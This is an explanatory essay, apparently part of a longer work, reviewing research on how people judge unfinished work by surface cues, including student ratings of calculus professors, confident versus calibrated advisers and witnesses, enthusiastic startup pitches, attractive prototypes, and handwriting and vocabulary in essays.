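Carrell and West had records for 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. They checked the random assignment by comparing each class with 10,000 simulated ones and found almost no evidence that stronger students were assigned to particular professors.

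The setting is close to an ideal test of whether people can judge the long-run value of an intermediate step, in this case the calculus course. Students rate the course before they know how later courses will go. Their results in those courses then provide a measure of its long-run value that neither the students nor the calculus professor controls. The calculus score provides a short-run measure, so we can see which of the two the ratings follow.

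Carrell and West estimated each professor's value added, which is how much better or worse students did than expected from their backgrounds. They calculated it separately for the calculus course and the later courses. Professors made a modest difference to both. A professor one standard deviation better raised a student's score by about 5% of a standard deviation, or roughly half a point out of 100.

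They then compared value added with the professors' average ratings. The table shows how many standard deviations higher or lower a professor's value added was for each extra point of rating.

| What students rated | Value added in calculus | Value added in later courses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-organised instruction | +0.51 | −0.46 |
| Knowledge of the material | +0.56 | −0.44 |
| Amount learned in the course | +0.59 | −0.47 |
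| Effectiveness in helping me learn | +0.54 | −0.45 |

Two further questions gave the same pattern. All six positive figures and three of the six negative ones were significant at the 5% level. The other three negative figures were significant only at the 10% level.

Professors' rankings on the last question in the table correlated at 0.36 with their rankings for calculus results and at −0.31 with their rankings for results in later courses. If the underlying scores are roughly normally distributed, a professor in the top half for ratings had about a 62% chance of being in the top half for calculus results, but about a 40% chance for later results. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh for calculus results.

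Students were therefore reasonably good at judging their learning in the current course, which is what the questions covered. It would be a mistake to treat their answers as a measure of lasting value.

Carrell and West go further and conclude that professors who excel at raising calculus scores harm their students' later performance. This is less certain. They do report a correlation of −0.68 between professors' rankings on the two kinds of value added. But their statistical model also gives a direct estimate of how much of a professor's effect on calculus scores carried over:

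ρ = covariance of the two effects / variance of the calculus effect = −0.0004 / 0.0028 ≈ −0.14.

A value of 1 would mean the whole gain lasted, and 0 would mean none of it did. The estimate is slightly negative but not significantly different from zero. The same figures imply a correlation of about −0.15 between the two effects, far weaker than −0.68. The comparison with ratings relies on the same estimates for individual professors, so its negative sign also needs caution. Carrell and West's 2008 working paper covered more subjects and reached a milder conclusion, that ratings were "poor predictors" of later achievement.

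The lack of carry-over is unlikely to be just noise in the later scores, because when a class did unusually well in calculus for reasons unrelated to its professor, almost all of that advantage persisted into the later courses.

### Why good calculus results might not last

Carrell and West offer three explanations but say they can only speculate about which is right. One is that professors see the exam in advance, so some may teach closely to it while others spend time on broader understanding. Consistent with this explanation, professors with more than three years of teaching at the academy had lower value added in calculus, by 0.79 standard deviations, and higher value added in later courses, by 0.66.

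The second explanation is that students who study for a predictable exam develop poor study habits or overestimate their ability. The third is that students with a disappointing calculus grade work harder afterwards to make up for it. If so, their later results are due partly to their own extra effort and not only to their calculus professor's teaching.

None of the explanations requires the highly rated professors to have been smoother speakers, and Carrell and West did not measure delivery. Their study shows how students' approval partway through their education relates to their later results, whatever the reason for that approval. Delivery probably contributed to the ratings, since it strongly affects ratings in experiments. In a study of real classes by Serra and McNeely (2020), which Witherby and Carpenter cite, students' ratings of an instructor's fluency correlated at 0.74 with their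 ratings of the instructor's effectiveness.

Other studies have compared instructors' ratings with students' scores on exams set by someone other than the instructor. Of those that Carpenter and colleagues list, two found that students of better-rated instructors knew more, two found no relationship and one found a negative relationship. With results this mixed, a high rating is weak evidence of how much a particular instructor's students learned.

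Universities nevertheless reward good ratings. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2005 survey in which 87% of administrators said they used student ratings in decisions such as promotion, tenure and merit pay. Witherby and Carpenter advise instructors worried about their ratings to work on delivering lectures more fluently. Judging by their own experiments, this would improve ratings without much effect on test scores. It could still leave students worse off if instructors rehearsed in time they would otherwise spend preparing harder problems.

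## Confident advisers and confident witnesses

In the lecture experiments, the instructor's confidence showed only in her manner. Advisers and witnesses often also state how sure they are, in words or as a percentage, so others can compare their confidence with how often they are right. When people can easily make that comparison, they lose faith in an adviser who is confident but wrong. Otherwise, they tend to follow whoever sounds surer. People judging partial work usually can't make the comparison easily.

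### Confidence and calibration

The confidence heuristic is the assumption that someone who sounds more certain knows more and is right more often. Its reliability depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, and likewise at other levels of confidence.

Suppose two advisers each predict whether 100 stocks will rise or fall, and each gets 70 right.

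| | Calibrated adviser | Overconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in each prediction | 70% | 95% |
| Errors a client would expect | 30 | 5 |
| Actual errors | 30 | 30 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. For the overconfident adviser it is

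0.7 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.95)² ≈ 0.27.

Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. The overconfident adviser's predictions are as good as the calibrated adviser's, but a client who takes the percentages literally would be better off without them. A bet that gains £100 if a prediction is right and loses £300 if it is wrong is worth taking only if the prediction has more than a 75% chance of being right. If this bet were offered on each prediction, the calibrated adviser's client would decline all 100, while the overconfident adviser's client would accept them all, expect to make £8,000, and lose £2,000.

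Overconfidence of this kind is common even among people who have nothing to sell. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), call it excessive precision and distinguish it from overrating one's own performance and from thinking oneself better than other people. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the answer typically falls inside it less than half the time.

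### Two financial advisers with the same record

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments much like this example. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme estimates. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisers were right about the same number of the 24 stocks. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

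The students also thought the overconfident adviser knew more. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence affected how many correct predictions students thought each had made. Confidence therefore changed how students saw a track record they had some information about, as well as filling in for a missing one.

The task may have exaggerated the preference. If students only want to know whether a stock will rise, an adviser who says 55% tells them little, and they may have liked extreme answers because these separated good stocks from bad more clearly. A third of the students still chose the calibrated adviser.

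### When a confident witness makes a mistake

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error could reverse the advantage of sounding sure. In one experiment, summarised by the British Psychological Society, people compared a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. They then found the unconfident witness more credible.

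The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it let people test how reliable each witness's confidence was. Reviewers can run a similar test by checking a few of an author's claims. Suppose an author sounds 95% sure of everything and is either calibrated, with 5% of claims wrong, or overconfident, with 30% wrong. One error multiplies the odds that the author is overconfident by 0.30 / 0.05 = 6. One correct claim multiplies them by 0.70 / 0.95 ≈ 0.74, so it takes about six correct claims to offset one error. If the author had claimed to be only 70% sure, an error would be much weaker evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated author would also be wrong 30% of the time.

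In a 2008 follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney asked people to choose between two witnesses who contradicted each other. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. The researchers proposed that people presume others are well calibrated until they see evidence about their calibration, and then rely on that evidence. The paper's definition of calibration, being confident when right and unconfident when wrong, is looser than the one forecasters use.

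People who are exposed as overconfident do not always lose their standing. In 2013 Kennedy, Anderson and Moore found that people who showed confidence through their posture and tone of voice kept a higher status even after others learned that they had overrated their abilities. One possible reason is that a firm voice, unlike a definite statement, cannot be proved false.

### When track records are hard to see

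Price and Stone's students kept favouring the overconfident adviser, while Tenney's participants turned against the overconfident witness. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the difference lay in how easily people could see the errors. They tested this with a game in which participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs and could win prizes for accuracy. After each guess, participants received an estimate from an adviser who they believed had seen a full-body photograph, and could then revise their answer.

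The advisers were fictional, so the researchers could set their confidence and accuracy separately. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average, and hesitant ones 30% sure. Accurate advisers were right about all the first five photographs, and inaccurate ones were off by 20 to 40 pounds on each.

In the first study, 184 people judged ten photographs and learned the true weight after each of the first five. They rated the adviser who was confident and right 4.00 out of 5 for credibility, and the one who was hesitant and right 3.67. The adviser who was hesitant and wrong got 2.84, and the one who was confident and wrong got only 2.23. Sah and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the advice:

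persuasiveness = |final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|.

Someone who first guessed 150 pounds, received an estimate of 180 and settled on 174 would have moved 24/30, or 0.8, of the way towards the adviser's estimate. Participants moved 0.84 of the way towards accurate advisers and 0.54 towards inaccurate ones. The advisers' confidence made no significant difference.

The second study, with 377 people, varied whether participants could learn how accurate their adviser had been. The table shows how far they moved towards the advice.

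| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference was significant only when feedback was for sale or unavailable. Without feedback, people moved about as far towards right advice as wrong advice (0.77 and 0.79), because they had no way to tell the two apart. It was reasonable for people to presume that confident advisers were more accurate and give them more weight, but the researchers had made confidence unrelated to accuracy.

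People without feedback gave the adviser who was confident and right a credibility rating of 3.54, compared with 4.41 from people who could see that the adviser was right, but they followed the advice just as closely.

When feedback was for sale, it cost one lottery ticket, and a photograph could earn at most two. It also came after the final guess, so it could help only with later photographs. Declining to buy it may therefore often have been sensible. Of people with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one, so people were less likely to check the advisers who could do the most damage if they were wrong. People who never bought feedback moved their guesses 0.83 of the way towards confident advisers and 0.42 of the way towards hesitant ones, while buyers moved equally far towards both. But buyers may have been more careful to begin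 with, so the feedback itself may not explain the difference.

Real track records are harder to read than five right or five wrong answers in a row. An adviser who is right 70% of the time has about a 17% chance of getting five in a row right, and will then look just like one who is nearly always right. An experiment described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) used more realistic records. Participants predicted the price of a fictitious stock with help from advisers who did better than chance, no better than chance, or worse. Even after meeting each adviser several times, participants followed the advice more than its accuracy warranted. The researchers attributed this partly to high initial expectations and partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits existing beliefs.

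### Advisers competing for clients

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) let advisers choose how confident to be while trying to sell their advice, whereas Sah and colleagues had set their advisers' confidence. In the first of three studies, advisers competed for customers, and in the second, each adviser had a single customer and no rivals. Advisers were overconfident in both studies, and it helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had to compete. In the third study, competition still drove overconfidence when some advisers were better than others.

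Ariely (2009), in *We’re Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise*, describes how Moore's market worked:

1. Volunteers earned money for correctly guessing the weight of people in photographs.
2. Four other volunteers acted as advisers. Each divided 100% among ten-pound ranges. One might put 70% on 170 to 179 pounds and 15% on each neighbouring range, while another put all 100% on a single range.
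3. Before each guess, the buyers saw every adviser's percentages but not the weight ranges they belonged to.
4. Each buyer chose one adviser and bought that adviser's answer.

Buyers tended to choose advisers who put most of their probability on one range. Over the rounds, advisers made their answers more precise but not more accurate.

The buyers' choices were reasonable in themselves, since an answer with 100% on one range would be worth more than one spread over three if every adviser were honest and well calibrated. But because buyers paid for concentrated percentages, advisers had a reason to concentrate them whatever they knew. Goodhart's law applies to confidence here as it does to polish. Competition probably makes the problem worse, because an adviser with rivals has to seem surer than all of them, not just worth buying from.

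Some advisers may deliberately express more confidence than people who make the same judgments in private, which Van Zant (2021) calls strategic overconfidence. But choosing advisers by their confidence would produce overconfident advice even if every adviser were honest. Suppose that all advisers are right 70% of the time and that their honest estimates of their own accuracy average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The surest of four advisers will claim about 80% on average, and the surest of ten about 85%, although each is still right only 70% of the time.

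Clients' preference for confident advisers can make the whole group more confident over time. Suppose half of the advisers say they are 70% sure and half say 95%, though all are right 70% of the time. As with Price and Stone's students, a surer adviser attracts twice as many clients as a cautious one. New advisers adopt the style of whoever trains them, and the advisers with the most clients train the most newcomers. The ratio of sure to cautious advisers then doubles with each generation, from 1:1 to 8:1 after three. The average stated confidence rises from 82.5% to about 92% without any adviser lying or changing their mind.

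Some evidence suggests that people pick up confidence from one another. In *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence*, Cheng, Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned people to pairs and found that partners came to overrate their own performance to a similar degree. Votes for assertive chatbot answers could have the same effect, even if the chatbot's builders don't intend it.

Checking advisers' answers afterwards may not be enough to stop this. Backus and Little (2018) use a mathematical model to analyse when an expert who wants to seem competent will say "I don't know". Incompetent experts are less likely to have an answer, so admitting ignorance makes an expert look incompetent. In the model, the threat of fact-checking is never enough by itself to make uninformed experts admit it. They are more likely to admit it if the client can find out that nobody could have answered the question,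 because saying "I don't know" then no longer looks like incompetence.

Prizes for accuracy can also encourage false certainty. *WOMAC* (2025) points out that weaker experts can easily win a prediction contest by luck, which may give better ones an incentive to skew their forecasts to imitate them. Suppose ten forecasters know that each of five independent events has a 70% chance of happening. Nine say 70% and the tenth says 100%. The tenth will get the best Brier score if all five events happen. Exaggerating therefore raises that forecaster's chance of winning from 10% to about 17%, even though it makes the forecasts worse on average. Paying each forecaster according to their own score would remove this incentive, because honest probabilities earn the best expected Brier score.

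### Eyewitnesses before and after feedback

In most of the experiments above, researchers set confidence independently of accuracy. The results show how heavily people rely on confidence, but not how well it predicts accuracy outside the laboratory. Sah and colleagues note that when researchers let people express their own confidence, it often correlates with accuracy, though sometimes weakly or not at all.

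How well confidence predicts accuracy depends partly on where the confidence comes from. *Two heads sometimes better than one* (Bower) reports the psychologist Asher Koriat's finding that groups of two or three often do well to follow their most confident member. People tend to be most confident in opinions that most others share, and on matters of general knowledge the majority is usually right. When the majority is wrong, following the most confident member leads the group to the wrong answer. There may be no well-founded majority opinion about an original proof or a new design, so its author's confidence could be a poorer guide.

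Research on eyewitnesses shows that a person's confidence can become a less reliable guide to their accuracy over time. In a police lineup, a witness looks at a suspect among "fillers", people the police know are innocent. Wixted and Wells (2017) reviewed the research and concluded that a witness's confidence is a good guide to accuracy if the police record it at the first identification and run the lineup properly. A proper lineup has only one suspect, who does not stand out from the fillers. The officer running it does not know who the suspect is, and warns the witness that the culprit may not be there. Under these conditions, highly confident witnesses are usually right, and those with low confidence are much more often wrong.

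Fillers, the lineup members known to be innocent, protect innocent suspects from guesses. In a lineup of one suspect and five fillers, a witness who guesses will pick the suspect one time in six, and any other choice is a known error. If all six people are suspects, every guess incriminates a suspect.

Wixted and Wells describe how police practices made eyewitness confidence misleading before people understood the dangers. An officer might show a witness a lineup of only suspects and, after a hesitant identification, say that the choice was clearly right. The witness would sound surer when next asked. At trial, the jury would see an honest, confident witness and might convict an innocent person. The witness remembered no more than before, and the extra confidence came from the officer. An author can become surer of a draft in the same way after praise from colleagues who haven't checked it.

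Researchers examined DNA exoneration cases in which a witness had misidentified the defendant, and in every one the witness was highly confident at trial. Wrongful convictions would include many confident mistakes even if such mistakes were rare, because juries are more likely to convict on confident testimony. The cases therefore don't show that confident witnesses are usually wrong in court, but they do show that confidence at trial offers little protection against error, and that a jury needs to know how sure the witness was when first identifying the defendant.

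### Whether people dislike uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found that people do not always think less of advisers who admit doubt. Across its 11 studies, 4,806 participants forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice, and then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers. As in earlier research, they thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not dislike advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one outcome was "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, most people choosing between two advisers leaned towards the one whose advice included uncertainty. The exception was "probably", which people disliked when an otherwise confident adviser used it.

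An adviser can therefore express doubt about the weather without seeming incompetent, for example by saying "there is a 70% chance of rain" in a confident voice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) then tested whether people follow such advice when money depends on it. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants chose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one study, they were at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, although not every difference was significant.

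These results are hard to reconcile with those of Price and Stone, in which both advisers gave numerical probabilities and students preferred the adviser whose probabilities were more extreme. People's preferences may depend on how predictable they think the event is. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did better tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation suggested that certainty was justified. Price and Stone had found that students who enjoy effortful thinking were, if anything, more drawn to the overconfident adviser. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because people who enjoy thinking are not necessarily good at it.

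It is unclear how much of this applies when the stakes are high. Laboratory studies generally find that people give too little weight to advice and stay close to their first opinion. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) analyses decisions on a Norwegian television game show and suggests that these studies may misrepresent how people take advice in public and for high stakes.

Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who make several predictions can seem more expert by varying their confidence, even if they sound less sure on average. Varied confidence is often a good sign. Suppose an adviser is 90% sure of half of the predictions and 50% sure of the rest, and is right 90% of the time on the first half and 50% on the second. This adviser is right 70% of the time overall, like the two in the first example, but has a Brier score of 0.17, better than the 0.21 of the adviser who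 always says 70%. An adviser who learned that clients like variety could say 90% and 50% at random. That adviser would seem just as discerning but would score 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time.

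## Startup pitches and attractive prototypes

Investors who hear a startup pitch have to judge a business that barely exists. But unlike most partial work, startups leave a public record within a few years of how they turned out, such as hiring, further fundraising or an inactive website. Researchers can therefore compare investors' impressions with later results, much as Carrell and West compared students' ratings with results in later courses. In a study of more than a thousand pitches, founders who sounded enthusiastic were more likely to get funding, but their startups later did worse than other funded startups.

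### A thousand pitch videos

Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, studied applications to five American accelerators, programmes that give young companies a small investment and help them develop. Applicants record a short video about their team and idea, usually posted on YouTube or Vimeo. The researchers found 1,139 of these videos from 2010 to 2019, half of them no longer than 68 seconds. The accelerators had funded 97 of the startups, or 8.5%. Each accelerator gave the same amount to every startup it chose in a given year, so each decision was a yes or no.

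Software scored three parts of the delivery:

- **Face.** Ten times a second, it estimated how happy, sad, angry, afraid or disgusted each speaker looked.
- **Voice.** It estimated how excited and how positive each speaker sounded.
- **Words.** It counted words that were positive or negative, and words that conveyed warmth or ability.

Hu and Ma combined the scores into a single "Pitch Factor", weighted to capture as much of the variation between videos as possible. The factor mostly reflects tone of voice, so the main results are about founders who sound enthusiastic. Vocal excitement had a loading (a measure of how closely a score is related to the factor) of 0.91 and vocal positivity had 0.88, compared with only 0.08 for happy faces and 0.06 for warm words.

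It is less certain that the software measures the enthusiasm people perceive. When people watched two videos and chose the more positive one, their choice matched the software's result almost 90% of the time. But when 115 people rated videos one at a time, their ratings explained only about 1% of the variation in the Pitch Factor. Single ratings are noisier than direct comparisons, but the relationship is still surprisingly weak.

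A startup that scored one standard deviation higher on the Pitch Factor was 3 percentage points more likely to get funding, an increase of about a third. Accelerators funded 12.3% of the most enthusiastic fifth of startups and 6.1% of the least enthusiastic fifth. The effect fell to 2.4 points after Hu and Ma allowed for what the founders said and for their education and experience. Unmeasured differences between founders could still explain the effect, but they would have to matter about two and a half times as much as the measured ones, even on the least favourable assumptions the researchers tried.

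Delivery seemed to matter more for women. The same increase in the Pitch Factor raised the chance of funding by 7.4 points for all-female teams and 1.6 points for all-male teams, although this difference just missed significance at the 5% level. Founders who talked more about ability were less likely to get funding, which is surprising if investors are looking for able founders.

### Comparing the startups that got funding

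Hu and Ma then looked at how 270 startups with early funding, from an accelerator or another investor, were doing in August 2023. Each extra standard deviation of the Pitch Factor was associated with roughly 25% fewer employees, a 3.3-percentage-point lower chance of raising venture capital, and a 3.8-percentage-point lower chance of being acquired or listed on a stock exchange.

The researchers think investors set a lower bar for enthusiastic founders and so fund some weaker startups. They do not conclude that enthusiasm harms a business, and Hu told UBC Sauder, a Canadian business school, that positivity isn't a bad thing in itself.

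Their reasoning follows the economist Gary Becker's test for bias. Suppose an investor cares only about success and funds every startup with at least a 10% chance of it. The startups that only just qualify should then succeed about 10% of the time, whether their founders sounded lively or flat. If those with lively founders succeed only 5% of the time, the investor is giving delivery too much weight. Replacing a few of them with the best rejected startups whose founders sounded flat would improve the results.

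Researchers usually can't tell which startups only just qualified for funding, so they compare averages over all the funded ones. An invented example shows how these averages can mislead. Each column describes 100 funded startups, and the investor knows each one's true chance of success.

| | Flat pitches | Lively pitches, same bar | Lively pitches, lower bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups that only just qualified | 50 | 80 | 40 |
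| Their chance of success | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Startups with a 30% chance of success | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| Average chance of success | 20% | 14% | 20% |

In the middle column, the investor treats everyone alike, but startups with lively founders do worse on average because fewer of them are outstanding. In the last column, the investor favours lively founders, but the averages don't show it.

Hu and Ma acknowledge that their interpretation depends on how startups' prospects are distributed. In an appendix, they consider an unbiased investor choosing from two groups of startups, lively and flat, whose prospects are equally varied but somewhat better overall in the lively group. This investor funds more of the lively startups, and those do better on average than the flat ones it funds. In Hu and Ma's data, the funded lively startups did worse, which points to bias if prospects are equally varied.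 But the flat group could be more mixed, with more hopeless startups and also more run by brilliant engineers who dislike being filmed. An unbiased investor would reject the hopeless ones, and the flat startups that remained could then do better on average than the lively ones.

Across all 1,139 applicants, startups with enthusiastic founders also did worse, though by less, with about 7% fewer employees. But this result isn't conclusive, because the analysis adjusts for whether a startup got early funding, so it largely compares funded startups with each other and rejected ones with each other. An unenthusiastic founder who won funding probably had some other strength, so this comparison can make enthusiasm look like a worse sign than it is.

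Investors may have a good reason to reward delivery, since a founder who can win them over may also be able to win over customers and recruits. But the enthusiastic founders hired fewer people and raised less money than the others, which is fairly good evidence against a large benefit from sounding excited in a recording. It is weaker evidence about selling in person, which a one-minute video hardly tests.

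### Mistaken forecasts and simple liking

Investors might fund enthusiastic founders because they expect them to succeed, or just because they like them. To separate these explanations, Hu and Ma had 102 Yale business students watch ten pitches each. The students decided whether to invest in each startup and estimated its chance of surviving for three years if it got funding. Accurate estimates and good investments earned them course points.

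The average estimate was 31%. An extra standard deviation of the Pitch Factor raised the estimate by 2.3 points, but the actual survival rate of funded startups fell by 9.9 points, a drop significant only at the 10% level. Students also favoured enthusiastic founders more than their own estimates could explain, which suggests that liking the founders played a part.

Hu and Ma attribute about four fifths of the resulting bias to mistaken beliefs, but that figure counts the whole 12.2-point gap between what students expected and what happened. Beliefs explain less of enthusiasm's effect on students' choices. An extra standard deviation of enthusiasm made students 10 points more likely to invest, which fell to 6.1 points once the researchers controlled for the students' survival estimates, a reduction of (10 − 6.1) / 10 = 39%. If the students had ignored enthusiasm when estimating survival,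 more than half of its effect on their choices would probably have remained.

### Passion and preparation

In *Visuals Dominate Investor Decisions about Entrepreneurial Pitches* (2021), the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay found that people who watched silent videos of pitches could tell which ones investors had chosen, and did so more accurately than people who were given the words.

The viewers were predicting investors' choices, not the startups' success, so this is evidence about what investors use and doesn't show that they were wrong to use it. In the Wisconsin School of Business's *Entrepreneurs Need Stage Presence*, Tsay suggests that how presenters carry themselves may reflect how prepared and committed they are.

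*Investors Prefer Entrepreneurial Ventures Pitched by Attractive Men* (2014) reports that investors preferred pitches presented by men to those presented by women, even when the content was the same. Attractive men did especially well, while attractiveness made no difference for women.

Chen, Yao and Kotha (2009) measured founders' displayed passion separately from their preparedness. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they developed one scale for visible excitement, such as whether a founder's face lights up, and another for how deeply the founder had thought about the idea. They asked 55 investors to rate 31 presentations at a university business plan competition. In this study and in a laboratory experiment, preparedness made investors more willing to fund a venture, but displayed passion did not.

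Other studies have similar findings. *How to Pitch to and Interact with Business Angels* analyses real pitches to wealthy individuals who invest their own money, and finds a benefit from preparedness but not from passion. VCU News (2012) describes a study of televised pitches in which well-prepared entrepreneurs received more funding, whatever their project. Researchers have also hired an actor to give the same pitch to 273 people, with and without enthusiasm, after describing the entrepreneur as either experienced or inexperienced. *Entrepreneurs Should Emphasize Expertise Over Enthusiasm*, from National Mortgage Professional, states the lesson in its title.

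These findings seem to contradict Hu and Ma's, but sample size may explain part of the difference. A 3-point increase in an 8.5% chance of funding corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. With 31 presentations, a correlation would have to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so the competition study would probably have missed an effect as small as Hu and Ma's. Investors who can ask questions may also rely less on tone of voice than accelerator staff sorting through short videos.

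Preparedness is still a cue that investors infer from the presentation, but it is probably harder to fake than excitement, since a founder who can explain what competitors charge has usually had to find out. Fernando Fischmann's *For Founders, Preparation Trumps Passion* describes then-unpublished research by Utpal Dholakia and colleagues at Rice University, in which passion was unrelated to founders' results a few years later but preparedness mattered. If that finding holds up, investors in the smaller studies were using the better cue.

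Investors don't always favour the smoothest pitch either. ESCP Business School's *What Investors Really Hear in a Startup Pitch* reports that, across 547 pitches at the startup event TechCrunch Disrupt, investors favoured founders whose language showed more complex thinking. In *Content vs Design in Startup Pitch Decks* (2025), well-designed slides improved investors' first reactions, but only better substance made them more likely to invest. Good design could still determine which decks get a second look when an investor has hundreds to review.

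### Beautiful screens

Software can look finished long before it works, so people often judge it by its appearance too. In *What is beautiful is usable* (Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar, 2000), participants used a simulated cash machine with either an attractive or an ugly screen layout. Some versions were also harder to use, for example because of added delays. Before using the machine, participants expected the attractive layouts to be easier to use. Afterwards, they still rated them as more usable, and the real difference in usability had no significant effect on their ratings.

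In *Is beautiful really usable?*, Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012) built four versions of an online shop, combining good or poor looks with good or poor usability, and had 80 people search for products in them. The shop's looks did not affect how usable people thought it was, but its usability affected how beautiful they thought it was after using it, apparently because a frustrating shop put them in a worse mood.

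The severity of the usability problems may explain the difference. Tuch and colleagues made the poor version seriously frustrating, and suggest that the effect reverses only under such conditions. An attractive screen may keep users from noticing a slight delay, but not a search that keeps failing. If so, beauty misleads most when people have only looked at a product or tried it briefly, which is how a client usually sees a prototype.

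Attractiveness can also affect how well people use a product. In an experiment by Sonderegger and Sauer (2010), teenagers used one of two simulated mobile phones that worked identically but looked different. Those with the more attractive phone rated it more usable and finished their tasks faster. Their higher ratings were therefore partly right about their own experience, even though the phone was not designed to be any easier to use.

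### Prototypes that look finished

The software developer Joel Spolsky described a related problem in his 2002 essay *The Iceberg Secret, Revealed*. He compared software to an iceberg, because the visible interface takes only about a tenth of the work. Clients who aren't programmers don't know this, he wrote, so when they see a beautiful screen they think the program is almost done. The developers may then spend a year on the parts nobody can see, while the client wonders why nothing is happening. Spolsky advised making unfinished parts look unfinished, for example with scrawled icons for buttons that don't work yet.

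Spolsky was writing from experience and did not test his claim. It also differs from the claim about beauty and usability. A client may be right that a screen is well designed and still be wrong about how much work remains. The screen's polish is almost useless for estimating the remaining work, because a designer can draw the same screen before or after anyone has written the code.

Designers often also claim that people criticise rough prototypes more freely because they look easy to change. Architects seem to share this view. Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues (1996) showed architects a sketch-like picture of a building and more exact computer images of it. The architects thought the sketch was better for presenting an early design and more likely to get people discussing it. But the study covered only architects' preferences, so it doesn't show what clients would say about each picture.

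Researchers who count the problems people find have seen little clear advantage in rough prototypes. Walker, Takayama and Landay (2002) tested hand-drawn and finished-looking versions of websites, both on paper and on a computer, and found that the two revealed usability problems about equally well. But the participants were trying to complete tasks, so they ran into problems whether or not they felt free to criticise. A client watching a demonstration isn't carrying out tasks, so the prototype's polish might matter more.

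Showing people alternatives may do more to encourage criticism. Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues (2006), in *Getting the right design and the design right*, asked people to evaluate either one design or three that did the same things in different styles. People who saw a single design rated it higher and were more reluctant to criticise it than people who saw it alongside two others. Neither group offered many useful suggestions.

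## Essays, papers and cover letters before and after polish became cheap

Until a few years ago, good writing was harder to fake than a finished-looking screen. A clear essay, or a job application that dealt with the employer's problem, took time, and people who spent that time often took care over other things too. Writing either one now takes much less time with a language model. Researchers have compared how well good writing predicted good work before and after this change. The link has largely disappeared on one large hiring platform, and it seems to have reversed in scientific papers written with AI help.

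### Handwriting and long words

Some of the oldest experiments on polish concern handwriting. In 1927 a researcher named James asked teachers to mark four average compositions by high-school students, two in good handwriting and two in bad. Two months later the teachers marked them again with the handwriting swapped. Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011) report in *It Is More Than Just the Message* that legibility alone made a difference of nine points. Most later experiments found a similar effect. Neat or typed essays got higher marks than untidy ones in all but one of the studies reviewed in *Legibility and the rating of second language writing*.

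*On Writing Legibly* (Greifeneder et al., 2010) reports three experiments in which people rated essays more highly when the handwriting was easy to read. The paper links this bias to processing fluency, but also reports that people can correct for it.

Expectations also matter. Graham and colleagues describe a 1990 study in which markers preferred handwritten essays to typed ones, even though the handwriting was harder to read. They gave the handwritten essays the benefit of the doubt, but expected typed work to be fully edited and marked it down if it wasn't. When technology makes neatness easy, markers may give less credit for it and penalize untidy work more.

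Many writers also try to impress readers with their vocabulary. For *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. In his experiments, this backfired. He took excerpts from graduate school application essays and replaced either a third or all of the eligible nouns, verbs and adjectives with the longest synonyms in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Seventy-one students each read one excerpt, either original or altered, and decided whether to admit its author. On a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance), the average was 0.67 for the original excerpts, −0.17 for those with a third of the words replaced, and −2.1 for those with all of them replaced.

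Swapping words mechanically can produce clumsy sentences, so Oppenheimer also tried the reverse, replacing the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. Students' ratings of the author's intelligence rose from 4.26 to 4.80 out of 7. Students also thought Descartes was more intelligent when they read the simpler of two published translations, whether or not they knew he was the author.

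Each of these results is weak on its own, though they all point the same way. Oppenheimer reported all of them as statistically significant, but the test statistics for his first four experiments correspond to two-sided p-values of roughly 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.10. In the fifth experiment, with only 27 students, a printer low on toner made the essay hard to read, and students rated its author as *more* intelligent. Oppenheimer attributes this to students seeing why the text was hard to read and overcorrecting for it.

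Oppenheimer cites an earlier finding that students who used more long words in class assignments had higher test scores and exam grades, so long words are not necessarily a bad sign. The readers in his own studies were reacting to long words that served no purpose, but a hurried reader may not distinguish these from useful ones.

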